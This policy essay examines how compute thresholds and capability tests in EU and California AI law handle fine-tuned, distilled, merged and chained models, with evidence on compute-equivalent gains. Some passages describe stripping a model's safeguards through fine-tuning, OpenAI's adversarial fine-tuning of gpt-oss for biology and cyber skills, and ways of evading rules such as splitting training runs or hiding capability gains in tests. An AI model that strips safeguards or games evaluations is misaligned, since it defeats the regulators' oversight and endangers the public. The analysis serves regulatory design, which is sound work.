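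Dean and Larsen designed this log to verify a slowdown in AI development, but its records would also help to total training compute. Links between jobs would make it harder to present one training run as several, and the training flag would help to identify private synthetic data. Checking the total against a legal threshold would still require converting the log's chip-hours into operations, the unit the laws use.

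They estimate that additional safeguards could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company was trying to cheat. That is well below the 30% the European Commission allows for a single model, though the two figures aren't directly comparable. A company that ran 100,000 H100s for a year at 40% utilisation would perform about 1.2 × 10^27 operations. If the 6% error applied to that total, it would be about 7.5 × 10^25 operations, more than seven times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The records could therefore reveal a hidden training run at the frontier but might miss a smaller one that still exceeded the threshold.

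This proposal is also vulnerable to splitting training between companies. Dean and Larsen include external compute among the attacks that worry them most, because work at another company wouldn't appear in the database. They recommend that companies state explicitly that they aren't using external compute. The state laws alone would give such a statement little force. The laws prohibit frontier developers from making misleading claims about catastrophic risk, and large frontier developers from misrepresenting how they follow their frameworks, but these clauses don't mention compute totals.

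Combining affiliate aggregation with the "acting in concert" wording would close the clearest gap in the state laws with little added burden, and audited records would make those rules easier to enforce. Cloud reports are more useful for checking developers that rent most of their chips.

None of these remedies would cover unconnected firms that modify a model one after another, because the firms share no owner, plan or records. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, warn that modifications by separate companies can make rules for the original developers ineffective. They expect lawmakers will need to require original developers to reduce the risks from later modifications, for instance by limiting the changes others can make. They would add duties for modifiers only where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level, because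 modifiers are numerous and often know little about the original model.

This works when the original model is already above the threshold. For a chain of models that starts below it, the legislature would need something like the rule the EU dropped from its April 2025 draft, which gave the duties to the company whose training brought the total compute above the threshold.

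## Whether added compute predicts a change in capability

The EU's one-third criterion, the 25% line in the June text of SB 1047 and the 15% line that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed all measure a modification's compute as a share of the compute used to train the original model, on the assumption that a larger share indicates a larger change. If this assumption is wrong, a regulator could count every operation correctly and still identify the wrong modifications.

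The answer depends on what kind of change the regulator cares about. Williams and colleagues point out that a company can make somebody else's model riskier either by improving its capabilities or by weakening its safety features. Better capabilities can mean that the model improves at nearly everything or only at one task, so there are three quantities to keep apart:

- general capability, which is performance across many kinds of task;
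- one dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer networks;
- willingness to comply with harmful requests.

Added compute does not predict a change in willingness, because people can remove a model's safeguards with very little compute. The evidence on the other two is more mixed.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers measure improvements on many different tests, which makes them hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them all into training compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with compute C and then enhances it, for instance by fine-tuning it to use a calculator. If the same kind of model would need compute C′ to reach the same score without the enhancement, then:

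compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means the enhanced model does as well on that test as an ordinary model trained with five times the compute. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results, which often gave only a lower bound, and ran no experiments themselves. If a small enhanced model beats a large ordinary one, the gain is at least the large model's training compute divided by the small model's.

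Most of the gains were above 5 and many were above 20, while fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute.

| Enhancement | Added training compute | Gain | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | None | Over 9 | Many |
| WebGPT, which uses a web browser | About 0.01% | Over 13 | Question answering |
| Toolformer, which uses a calculator, a search engine and other tools | About 0.1% | Over 20 | Facts, arithmetic and dates |
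| InstructGPT, which follows instructions | About 0.3% | Over 3,900 | Human ratings of its answers |
| Minerva, fine-tuned on scientific papers | About 10% | About 5 | Science and technology |
| Minerva | About 10% | Over 67 | Hardest mathematics |

Minerva used the most compute of these fine-tunes, but it improved less on the science tests than Toolformer did on its own tests, even though Toolformer's share of compute was about a hundredth of Minerva's. On the hardest mathematics tests, the 8-billion-parameter version of Minerva outscored the 540-billion-parameter version of the model it was based on. A full count would add only 10% to Minerva's total, and all of these modifications are below the 15% threshold.

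The amount of compute still mattered somewhat, since Davidson and colleagues found that enhancements with larger gains tended to use more of it, either in fine-tuning or each time somebody ran the model.

These figures are easy to overinterpret. InstructGPT's enormous gain was measured on the human preferences its developers trained it to satisfy, and it gained nothing on many other language tests. Researchers also tend to report tests on which their method does well. If extra pre-training barely improves a score, matching even a modest improvement takes a huge C′, so the calculated gain is also huge. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the estimates were informative together.

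Later work has confirmed some of these doubts. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, which tried to extend the analysis, concluded that there was too little data for good forecasts and recommended studying tests of dangerous capabilities directly. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes controlled experiments of the kind Davidson and colleagues called for, but the experiments tested general algorithmic improvements on a model with only about 165 million parameters.

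The later estimate most relevant to a counting rule comes from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, assuming that o1 is GPT-4o with reasoning training. The paper fits a curve relating test scores to pre-training compute, uses it to estimate the compute that o1's score would have required, and divides that by GPT-4o's compute. The gain is about ninefold on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. The central estimate across several tests and models is about tenfold, with a range from 1 to 100 times. The paper estimates that the reasoning training most likely added less than 20% to the compute.

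Roughly half of the gain came from the training and half from letting the model think for longer. If the two effects multiply, each is worth a factor of about 3, the square root of 10. The training would then have improved test scores as much as a threefold increase in compute, while a full count of compute would rise by a factor of at most 1.2.

The improvement was also broad. Only about 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no gain, and most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points. Fiction writing and guessing where a photo was taken improved little. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks over-represent questions with easily checked answers, where reasoning training works best, and that its pairing of models is partly guesswork. Even so, the results are good evidence that fine-tuning with less than a quarter of the original compute can improve more than one narrow skill.

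### What a thousand examples can do

Much smaller amounts of training can also have a large effect. Muennighoff and colleagues trained their model s1 on only 1,000 examples, using about 0.0003% of the base model's training compute, and compared it with other models of the same size. MATH500 is a mathematics test, like AIME 2024, and all scores are percentages.

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
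|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base for s1 | None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1's 32B student | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

DeepSeek's student learned from 800 times as many examples as s1, but it beat s1's base model on AIME by only about twice as much as s1 did. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B learned from the same number of examples, but their scores differed by six problems. These models learned from different teachers, so the number of examples isn't the only difference between them.

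In Muennighoff and colleagues' more controlled comparisons, the choice of examples mattered far more than the amount of training. Models trained on 1,000 examples chosen at random, or by length or variety alone, scored roughly 30% lower on AIME on average than the model trained on the best 1,000. Training on the whole pool of 59,000 examples did not produce a substantially better model.

AIME is a small test, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. The gain on GPQA Diamond was about 15 questions out of 198, which is useful but not enough to make a mediocre model a leading one.

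### Abilities already in the base model

A defender of share-of-compute rules could reply that s1 only brought out an ability the base model already had. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which covers the same experiment, supports this view, describing reasoning ability as "latent in pretrained weights". Pistillo and Villalobos cite two studies of what fine-tuning does inside a model. Prakash and colleagues found that fine-tuning strengthened the mechanisms a model already used to track things mentioned in a text. Jain and colleagues found that it rarely altered the underlying capabilities and typically added a minimal transformation on top of them.

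Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge possible exceptions. They cite one in which further training with a different mix of objectives took 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute and drastically improved performance on other tasks.

The reply explains why small fine-tunes can work so well, but it gives little support to the share-of-compute rules. If most of the ability comes from the base model, the base model's training better predicts what the modified model can do. Other evidence suggests the same. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush reports that a coding model gained more from reinforcement learning when its earlier training had left it better at predicting text. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefited more from the same enhancement.

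Whether an ability is new or was already in the base model also makes little practical difference to a user. An assessment of s1's base model that didn't try to bring out its reasoning would have underestimated what another company could do with it with a few chip-hours of training.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

OpenAI tested what others could do with its open-weight gpt-oss models before it published them in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's most effective reinforcement learning methods to make a nearly finished version of the larger model as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. They assumed an expert adversary who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't train such a model from scratch.

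In biology, the fine-tuned model improved substantially on many tests, partly because it stopped refusing to answer and partly because it became more capable. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the four internal tests and lower on the other three. On four outside tests, it did about as well as o3 on average. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

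In cybersecurity, the training had almost no effect. The score on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks, neither o3 nor any version of the model completed an attack without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned models didn't reach "High" capability in either field.

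Wallace and colleagues attribute the difference between the two fields to what the model lacked. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, and it had already received a lot of reinforcement learning to correct them. They therefore expected targeted improvements and no large change in general capability.

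The study separates the three quantities unusually well. Willingness changed almost completely, while scores on general tests stayed about the same. Of the two dangerous skills, one improved and the other barely did. In the biology tests, a change in willingness is easy to mistake for a change in capability. The released model scored zero on one of them because it refused to answer, so part of the later improvement came only from its greater willingness to answer.

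A large budget can therefore produce little change in capability. Epoch AI assumes chip prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour and utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. Even at the highest price and lowest utilisation, $1 million buys about 6 × 10^22 FLOP on chips as fast as H100s. That exceeds the EU's fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for a company that modifies an ordinary model without knowing its original compute. The Commission's numerical test would indicate a significant change, even if the training had as little effect as it did in cybersecurity.

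This evidence comes from one 2025 model, and OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring result because it wanted to publish the model. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple. They think additional pre-training might have added more dangerous knowledge than reinforcement learning did.

### When reinforcement learning takes most of the compute

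Until recently, few modifications were large enough to show what happens above a third of the original compute. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI increased pre-training by a factor of about a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, but developers have since shifted towards large amounts of reinforcement learning on an existing pre-trained model. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because of this shift, as OpenAI had focused on further training of a smaller model. GPT-5 is the more capable of the two, so ranking them by compute would put them in the wrong order.

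The largest laboratories rarely publish how they divide their compute, but Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has published some figures. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pre-trained model, and that this later training took more compute than the pre-training. For a newer model, Composer 2.5, Cursor says 85% of the compute went to additional training and reinforcement learning. If the other 15% went to training the base model, Cursor added about 5.7 times the original compute, which is 17 times the amount required by the EU's one-third criterion.

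The 85% may be a share of chip time instead of operations. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. The middle of Epoch AI's assumed range is 12.5% utilisation for reinforcement learning and 25% for pre-training. If all the additional training ran at half the base model's utilisation, Cursor would still have added about 2.8 times the original compute. Cursor is the kind of modifier that the European Commission had in mind when it called its criterion forward-looking.

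Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents and first on a difficult programming test. This strong showing for a modified model suggests that very large modifications can be worthwhile. But the rankings cover only coding, and they don't separate what Cursor added from what the base model could already do.

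People disagree about how much reinforcement learning improves capability. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an industry newsletter, attributes major capability gains to the growth in compute for reinforcement learning. *How well does RL scale* argues that it scales "surprisingly poorly", because most of the gains come from letting models use longer chains of thought and only some remain when the length of the answer is fixed. Both can be right if the gains are real but take a lot of compute. In that case, an operation used for reinforcement learning changes the model less than one used for pre-training, although every counting rule gives them the same weight.

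### Compute used after training

Running a model for longer, or having it make many attempts, can improve its results without adding to its training total. Davidson and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a programming system, in which a 300-million-parameter model given a million attempts per problem outperformed a 9-billion-parameter model given a thousand, although the larger model took about 100 times as much compute to train. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more compute per use can usually replace a hundredfold increase in training compute, and they recommend that regulators take this into account. But forcing s1 to keep thinking raised its AIME score only from 50% to 57%, or two problems, before the gains ran out. Wu (2025) found in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* that most of the apparent scaling with this method came from cutting answers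 short at the lower end of the range, and that models trained with reinforcement learning benefit more from extra thinking. The developer also can't add this compute to a total before release, because it depends on how each user runs the model.

### Lines at 15%, 25% and a third

The examples fall on both sides of the proposed lines.

| Modification | Share of original compute | Lines exceeded |
|---|---|---|
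| s1 | 0.0003% | None |
| Minerva | About 10% | None |
| Reasoning training in early models | Probably under 20% | 15% at most |
| Composer 2.5 | About 570% | All three |

The first three had large measured effects for the compute they used, but none would meet the EU's criterion. The evidence also doesn't show that modifications start to have a much larger effect at some point between 15% and a third. The choice among these thresholds mostly determines how many companies a legislature regulates.

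The 15% threshold rests on the most specific scientific claim, since Pistillo and Villalobos derived it from a scaling law and intended it to detect new general capabilities. Reasoning training is a difficult case for this threshold because it improved scores on most of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, yet it would not count if it took 10% of the original compute. Lowering the threshold to 5% would include that training but still exclude s1, and it would also include many routine fine-tunes.

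The 25% line in SB 1047 depends less on this evidence, because it was mainly meant to divide responsibility between two companies. But a share of compute is a poor indicator of which company made the model dangerous, especially if the second one removed the safeguards.

The EU uses its one-third criterion as a sign of a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The evidence gives some support to this when a company exceeds a third. Such a company has spent heavily and has often used a lot of new data, so it is sensible to ask what it changed, though it may have changed very little. A share below a third, however, is weak evidence that the model hasn't changed much. The legal test in the guidelines allows for a significant change below a third, unlike the Commission's FAQ.

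These results do less to weaken the case for thresholds based on total compute, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Among models trained in similar ways, more compute still tends to produce greater general capability, and fine-tuning a more capable base can build on more existing ability. For a single dangerous skill, the training data and the base model's existing weaknesses matter more than the amount of compute. A company that adds 2% to a model's training compute using private data on software vulnerabilities may therefore deserve more scrutiny than one that adds 40% to improve the model's Portuguese.

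## How capability triggers would decide the same cases

Instead of counting compute, a regulator could test what a finished model can do. This kind of rule, called a capability trigger, avoids disputes over how to count rollouts, teacher models and inherited weights. But its drafters still have to decide which tests to use, who runs them, and which earlier model to compare the results with.

### Capability tests in the EU and California

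EU law already classifies models by capability, at least on paper. Passing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the AI Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The European Commission expects this level to rise as models improve, so a model released in 2029 might not qualify even if it is as capable as one that qualified in 2026.

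The Act requires the Commission to evaluate these capabilities with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. Under *Recital 111*, thresholds and benchmarks should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. The Commission is supposed to specify the tools in delegated acts, which are secondary laws the Act empowers it to adopt. Until it does, classification depends mainly on the compute presumption.

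To rebut the presumption, a provider can submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training hasn't finished. The Commission strongly advises adding information about anything else that affects capability, such as the architecture, the training techniques and the tools the model is expected to use. It also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP should have an easier case than one whose model used 8 × 10^25.

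If the Commission accepts the argument, the systemic-risk duties end when the Commission informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. A provider that was exempted because of modest benchmark scores, and then raised those scores with a little reinforcement learning, would probably have to notify again, because the duty here depends on how later training changed the model rather than on how much compute it used.

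The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP on its own initiative, or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. A provider with new reasons can ask for a reassessment after six months. Most of these criteria describe large, general and widely used models. A little-used model with one dangerous skill fits them poorly, although the Commission could still rely on its benchmark results.

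Early versions of California's SB 1047 also covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Developers would have judged this by common benchmarks. The legislature dropped the clause before passing the bill.

The clause had two problems. It referred to a model that may not have existed, since Pistillo and Villalobos knew of none above 10^26 operations at the end of 2024. It also fixed the level at 2024 performance, while training methods keep improving. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance to a third each year, a developer could match the 2024 model with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations in 2026 and 1.2 × 10^24 in 2028. The clause would then cover more and more models far behind the frontier.

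The EU's moving level avoids this and keeps the number of regulated companies small, but a fixed level is better for identifying dangerous models. A model capable enough to help with a serious cyberattack in 2026 will still be capable enough in 2029, however far other models have advanced.

### What developers' own frameworks do with derived models

The largest developers have their own capability thresholds. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defines a "High" level, at which a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" level, at which it could create new ones. The framework covers every new frontier model OpenAI plans to release, but it covers incremental updates and distilled models only if their capabilities have increased unexpectedly and significantly. It can also apply to an unchanged model if OpenAI changes how people can use it,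 for instance by allowing fine-tuning or publishing the weights.

Anthropic used to have a more mechanical rule. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a full assessment was due in either of two situations:

- The model had become notably more capable in risky fields, which Anthropic defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods).
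- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated since the last full assessment.

Under the six-month rule, Anthropic could not put off an assessment indefinitely by making many small changes. Anthropic replaced this version in February 2026 with a rewritten policy based on safety roadmaps and risk reports.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains much of the practical detail for systemic-risk models in the EU. It is part of a voluntary Code of Practice that providers can follow to comply with the Act. Providers that sign it define their own risk tiers and describe the safeguards they would need at each tier. They run a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market and lighter, often automated tests at trigger points along the way. They can define those points by time, training compute, stage of development or user access. They don't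 have to repeat any part of an earlier assessment that still fits the model.

The Code also has lighter requirements for some models that resemble an assessed one. For example, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a provider doesn't have to publish summaries for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". The provider compares the model with a reference model whose risks it has good reason to consider acceptable, normally because that model has been through the full process. Three conditions apply:

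1. The provider foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
2. The new model scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk.
3. The provider knows of no other difference between the models that is likely to increase the risk.

The provider must also know the reference model well. The Code assumes this for a provider's own models, but a company that downloaded somebody else's weights would need a lot of information from the original developer.

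### Absolute and incremental tests

These rules combine two kinds of test. In an absolute test, the regulator or developer checks whether a model reaches a set level, such as OpenAI's "High". In an incremental test, they check whether a particular change made the model more dangerous, as in the Code's comparison to a reference model.

Suppose a regulator tests how well a model can break into computer networks and scores it from 0 to 100. Under the absolute rule, duties apply to any model that scores 60 or more. Under the incremental rule, they apply to any change that raises the score by more than 10 points. Both thresholds are invented, as are the scores in these five cases.

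| Case | Training | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tune on software vulnerabilities | Base of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, plus 2 × 10^22 | 45 | 65 |
| Large fine-tune on Portuguese text | The same base, plus 8 × 10^24 | 45 | 45 |
| Distilled student | 4 × 10^24, including generation of the teacher's private outputs | No earlier version; the teacher scores 75 | 62 |
| Merged model | Shared base of 5 × 10^24, and two fine-tunes of 3 × 10^24 each | 55 and 48 | 62 |
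| Chain of five firms | Base of 9 × 10^24, and each firm adds 9 × 10^22 | 40 | 65, after five gains of 5 points |

Firm S trained the student model on Firm T's outputs. In the first two cases and in the chain, unconnected companies do the fine-tuning, and they know the base model's compute. A single provider makes the merged model.

| Case | EU compute rules | Absolute test | Incremental test |
|---|---|---|---|
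| Small fine-tune | 0.1% of the base: no new provider | Duties | Duties (up 20) |
| Large fine-tune | 40% of the base: new provider with systemic-risk duties | No duties | No duties |
| Distilled student | 4 × 10^24: below the threshold | Duties | Depends on the baseline |
| Merged model | 1.1 × 10^25: above the threshold | Duties | Up 7 from one part, up 14 from the other |
| Chain | 1% each, 9.45 × 10^24 in total: nobody | Duties from the fourth firm on | No duties at any step |

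The compute rules and the absolute test agree only on the merged model. None of the five models exceeds 10^26 operations, so the state laws would cover none of them. I chose the scores to separate the tests, so the table doesn't show how often they would disagree in practice.

### Every copy of a capable model

The absolute test does well in these cases partly because both fine-tuning companies start from a base that scores 45. If the base had scored 65, the Portuguese fine-tune would also have scored about 65 and triggered duties. A version fine-tuned to suggest recipes, or an exact copy on somebody's laptop, would have done the same. The test identifies dangerous models correctly, but it gives a modifier that added no danger the same duties as one that added a lot.

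This would affect many people. Williams and colleagues note that Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of others. If only 1% of them came from a base above the level, 9,000 models would need assessment. At $100,000 each, the assessments would cost $900 million, and most of the results would be nearly identical.

An absolute test can't deal with derivatives sensibly on its own. The obvious remedy is to exempt a copy if an existing assessment still describes it accurately, but deciding that requires somebody to compare the copy with the assessed model, which is an incremental test.

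### Choosing a baseline

The difficulty with an incremental test is choosing a baseline. The distilled student began as random weights, so it has no earlier version to serve as one. It scores 13 points below its teacher, but might score 25 points above a model of the same size trained without the teacher.

The student's abilities came from the teacher, so the teacher seems the natural baseline, but a comparison of their test scores would miss a change in who can use those abilities. Suppose Firm T offers the teacher only through an API, where it can monitor customers and block dangerous requests, and Firm S publishes the student's weights. People who couldn't misuse the teacher could then misuse the student. The Code's third condition could catch this if the provider considers how each model is released.

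The merged model has two parents, and the result depends on which one the regulator compares it with. If both parents were already public, comparing it with the better one makes sense, since anyone could have used that model. The merge then added only 7 points and carries no duties, even though it took the model's score past 60.

A developer could also compare its model with the best one anyone else has released. If an open model on the market already scored 70, none of the five cases would add anything by this measure. Some company safety frameworks have "marginal risk" clauses, which let a developer count only the risk its model adds to what is available elsewhere. This makes some sense, because withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is free to download. But if every developer uses the others as its baseline, one careless release lowers the standard for all of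 them. The AI Office seems to share this concern. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), the office reported in August that providers following the Code may rely on such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with strict requirements for evidence and procedure.

### Slow accumulation

In the chain, each firm raises the score by 5 points. None exceeds the incremental limit, although together they take the model from 40 to 65. As with a series of small updates under the state laws, the regulator should measure each change from the last model that had a full assessment. If that was the base model, the third firm's model is 15 points above it and needs an assessment.

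This is easy for a single developer, because it has all the earlier results. In a chain of unconnected firms, the third firm needs to know what the base model scored and exactly how its developer ran the test. Base developers could publish these results along with the weights, which would take little extra work once they had run the tests. Some results might be too sensitive to publish in full, but a score alone usually wouldn't help an attacker.

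Measurement error makes small steps even harder to detect. Suppose the test has 100 tasks and a model succeeds at about half of them. The standard errors, which measure how much the scores vary by chance, are then:

one score: √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 5 points

difference between two scores: √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7 points

A gain of 5 points is smaller than the standard error of the difference, so the firms in the chain might honestly report no change. If the errors in the two scores are independent, a change with no real effect would also appear to add more than 10 points about 8% of the time. Among 9,000 harmless derivatives, that is about 700 false alarms. With 400 tasks, the rate falls to about 0.2%, or around 20 false alarms. Comparing the models task by task would also reduce the error, because some of it comes from which tasks the test happens to include.

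### The practical costs of testing

One drawback of a capability trigger is that the result comes late, because nobody can test a model before it exists. Forecasts from smaller models and tests during training reduce the problem. They work better for general performance than for one dangerous skill, and a company fine-tuning on unusual data has no earlier runs to forecast from. A late result matters less for duties that apply on release, such as a transparency report, than for security measures meant to prevent theft of the weights during training.

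Tests can also understate what a model can do, as the s1 and gpt-oss experiments showed. A low score means little unless the testers tried hard to get a high one, for instance by removing refusals and giving the model good tools. Developers have little incentive to do this if a high score brings more duties. A modifier can also cheat on an incremental test by giving the base model the best available tools and its own version poor ones, which hides the gain.

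Removing safeguards makes a model more dangerous without making it more capable. The stripped model will score much higher than the original if testers leave the original's refusals in place, but the difference disappears if they first remove those refusals, as they should to measure capability fairly. A rule based on capability therefore needs a separate provision for the removal of safeguards.

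Many modifiers couldn't run serious tests. Testing for biological risks takes specialists and carefully guarded questions, and a five-person start-up has neither. A company that fine-tunes through an API may not have enough access to test the model thoroughly. Williams and colleagues also worry about the quality of safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use). If thousands of companies had to produce them, there might not be enough experts to write them or officials to read them.

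Modifiers can also weaken a model's safety training without noticing. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets had this effect. A company with no reason to suspect a problem would have no reason to test for one, so a purely voluntary system would miss these cases.

### Compute first, tests second

The usual proposal for a mixed rule is to use compute as a cheap filter and test only the models above the threshold. The EU's rebuttable presumption already comes close to this. The filter also spares small companies expensive tests, and developers know in advance that they may have to test their models.

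In the five cases, adding tests after a compute filter corrects only the mistake of flagging harmless models. The company with the Portuguese fine-tune exceeds the compute line, and tests could show that its changes added no danger. Current EU law wouldn't necessarily release the company, though, because a provider has to show that the whole model lacks high-impact capabilities, and the base may well have them. Nobody would test the student or any model in the chain, because none of them passes 10^25 FLOP. The small fine-tune would also go untested if the filter counted only the modifier's share of compute.

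Lowering the filter to 10^24 FLOP would cover the student and, if inherited compute counted, the chain. It would also cover every fine-tune of every base model above 10^24 FLOP, which would recreate the problem of too many copies. A better filter for derivatives would combine the amount of training compute with simple facts that the company modifying the model knows without running a test, such as whether the data concerned hacking or dangerous biology and whether the company removed safeguards.

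The EU can use its power to designate models to catch some that fall below the filter. But someone has to notice the model first, and a small fine-tune is easy to overlook among hundreds of thousands on a public site.

### Making the base developer test for modifications

Alternatively, the original developer can test what others could do with its model, as OpenAI did before it published gpt-oss. Expertise is scarce, and one developer with money and specialists can test on behalf of thousands of modifiers. If the model stays below the dangerous level even after the developer tries hard to raise its score, most derivatives need no test of their own.

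The developer also needs a safety margin, which Williams and colleagues call a buffer. Suppose the developer of the base model that scores 45 fine-tunes it on public data about software vulnerabilities and raises its score to 58. Because that is below 60, the developer publishes the weights, and a company with better private data then raises the score to 65. With a buffer of 10 points, the developer would have treated 58 as too high and either added safeguards or kept the weights private.

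A larger buffer gives more protection, but it also restricts more harmless models because of what somebody might do with them. Williams and colleagues think that rules on original developers could discourage innovation if developers forbid modifications outright to protect themselves. They also doubt that any developer can predict every risky modification.

Their list of possible duties for original developers goes beyond testing:

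- monitoring fine-tuning through an API, and withdrawing access from a customer who trains the model on, say, chemical weapons data;
- blocking fine-tuning above a set amount, for instance 10% of the original compute, or checking it more closely;
- vetting customers before letting them modify the model;
- specifying which modifications are safe, and at what point a modifier has probably used up the buffer.

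Most of these are impractical once the weights are public. The last is still useful for open models because it gives an honest modifier a clear limit to check against. A developer might state that its assessment holds for fine-tuning with up to 1% of the original compute on data unrelated to security. The company in the small fine-tune case would then know it needed its own tests, even though it was well below the one-third criterion.

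Williams and colleagues point out that if only the original developer has duties, it could set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning it isn't allowed to do itself. They suggest assigning the duties to whoever has economic control of the development, which resembles adding affiliates' compute together.

### Duties for some modifiers

For the minority of modifiers that might need direct duties, Williams and colleagues propose three questions for deciding who is in scope:

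1. Was the original model already regulated? If not, the modifier has no duties.
2. Did the modifier knowingly weaken the safeguards in a significant way? If so, it has duties, with a possible exemption if the original developer has shown that the model can't pose an unacceptable risk even without them.
3. Does the modifier have some other reason to believe that its change could have created an unacceptable risk? Regulators could list warning signs, such as a caution from the original developer, a large gain on tasks in a high-risk field, or heavy use of compute.

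They suggest setting the compute warning sign high at first, perhaps at 10% of the threshold that brings original models into scope. With the EU's threshold, that would be 10^24 FLOP, whatever the size of the base model. A modifier in scope would register with the authority and then show either that its change didn't raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had dealt with the risk.

The small fine-tune is in scope under this scheme because the base model is regulated and the company knows that it trained on vulnerability data and made the model much better at hacking. The Portuguese fine-tune is probably in scope too, because it used 8 × 10^24 FLOP, but the company can satisfy the regulator by showing that the model's hacking score hasn't changed. Both outcomes seem right, and both are better than the outcomes under the EU compute rules.

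The scheme misses the other three cases if the regulated models are those above 10^25 FLOP. The student isn't a modified version of its teacher in the ordinary sense, the merged model's parts each took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the chain starts from an unregulated base. Williams and colleagues chose this limit deliberately because they want duties on modifiers to support the existing rules, not extend them to new models. They accept that even a less advanced model could in theory become dangerous if someone improved it enough. A company that trained the merged model itself would still have duties as an original developer, so the serious gaps are the student and the chain.

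The scheme also depends on the modifier's judgement about what counts as unacceptable, so a careless company might not register at all, and a careful one might register when it doesn't need to. Williams and colleagues accept this because modifications vary and techniques change quickly. They would introduce these duties only if harm from modified models continued despite voluntary guidance and rules for original developers. They found surprisingly few verified cases of such harm as of early 2025, though they note that it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

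They also considered relying on ordinary liability law, under which a company pays if its carelessness causes harm. Legislators then wouldn't have to predict the danger. But the victim would have to show what the modifier did to the model and that this caused the harm, usually without access to the training records. Compensation is also a poor substitute for preventing a catastrophe.

I think the most promising combination is for base developers to publish their test results and safe limits, and for modifiers to run a short automated test only when they exceed those limits. Only a large gain since the last full assessment would require expert testing. This would handle the small fine-tune and the Portuguese one at low cost, and the chain too if its base developer had run the tests. It would miss distillation by an unconnected company, for which a regulator would still need an absolute test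 of the student.

### The Commission's review of the threshold

The European Commission has faced pressure to change its compute threshold since before the Code of Practice was finished. In a statement published with the Code in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, create a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption it triggers, and explore thresholds based on other factors, including capability.

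Later that month, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and a way to rebut the presumption.

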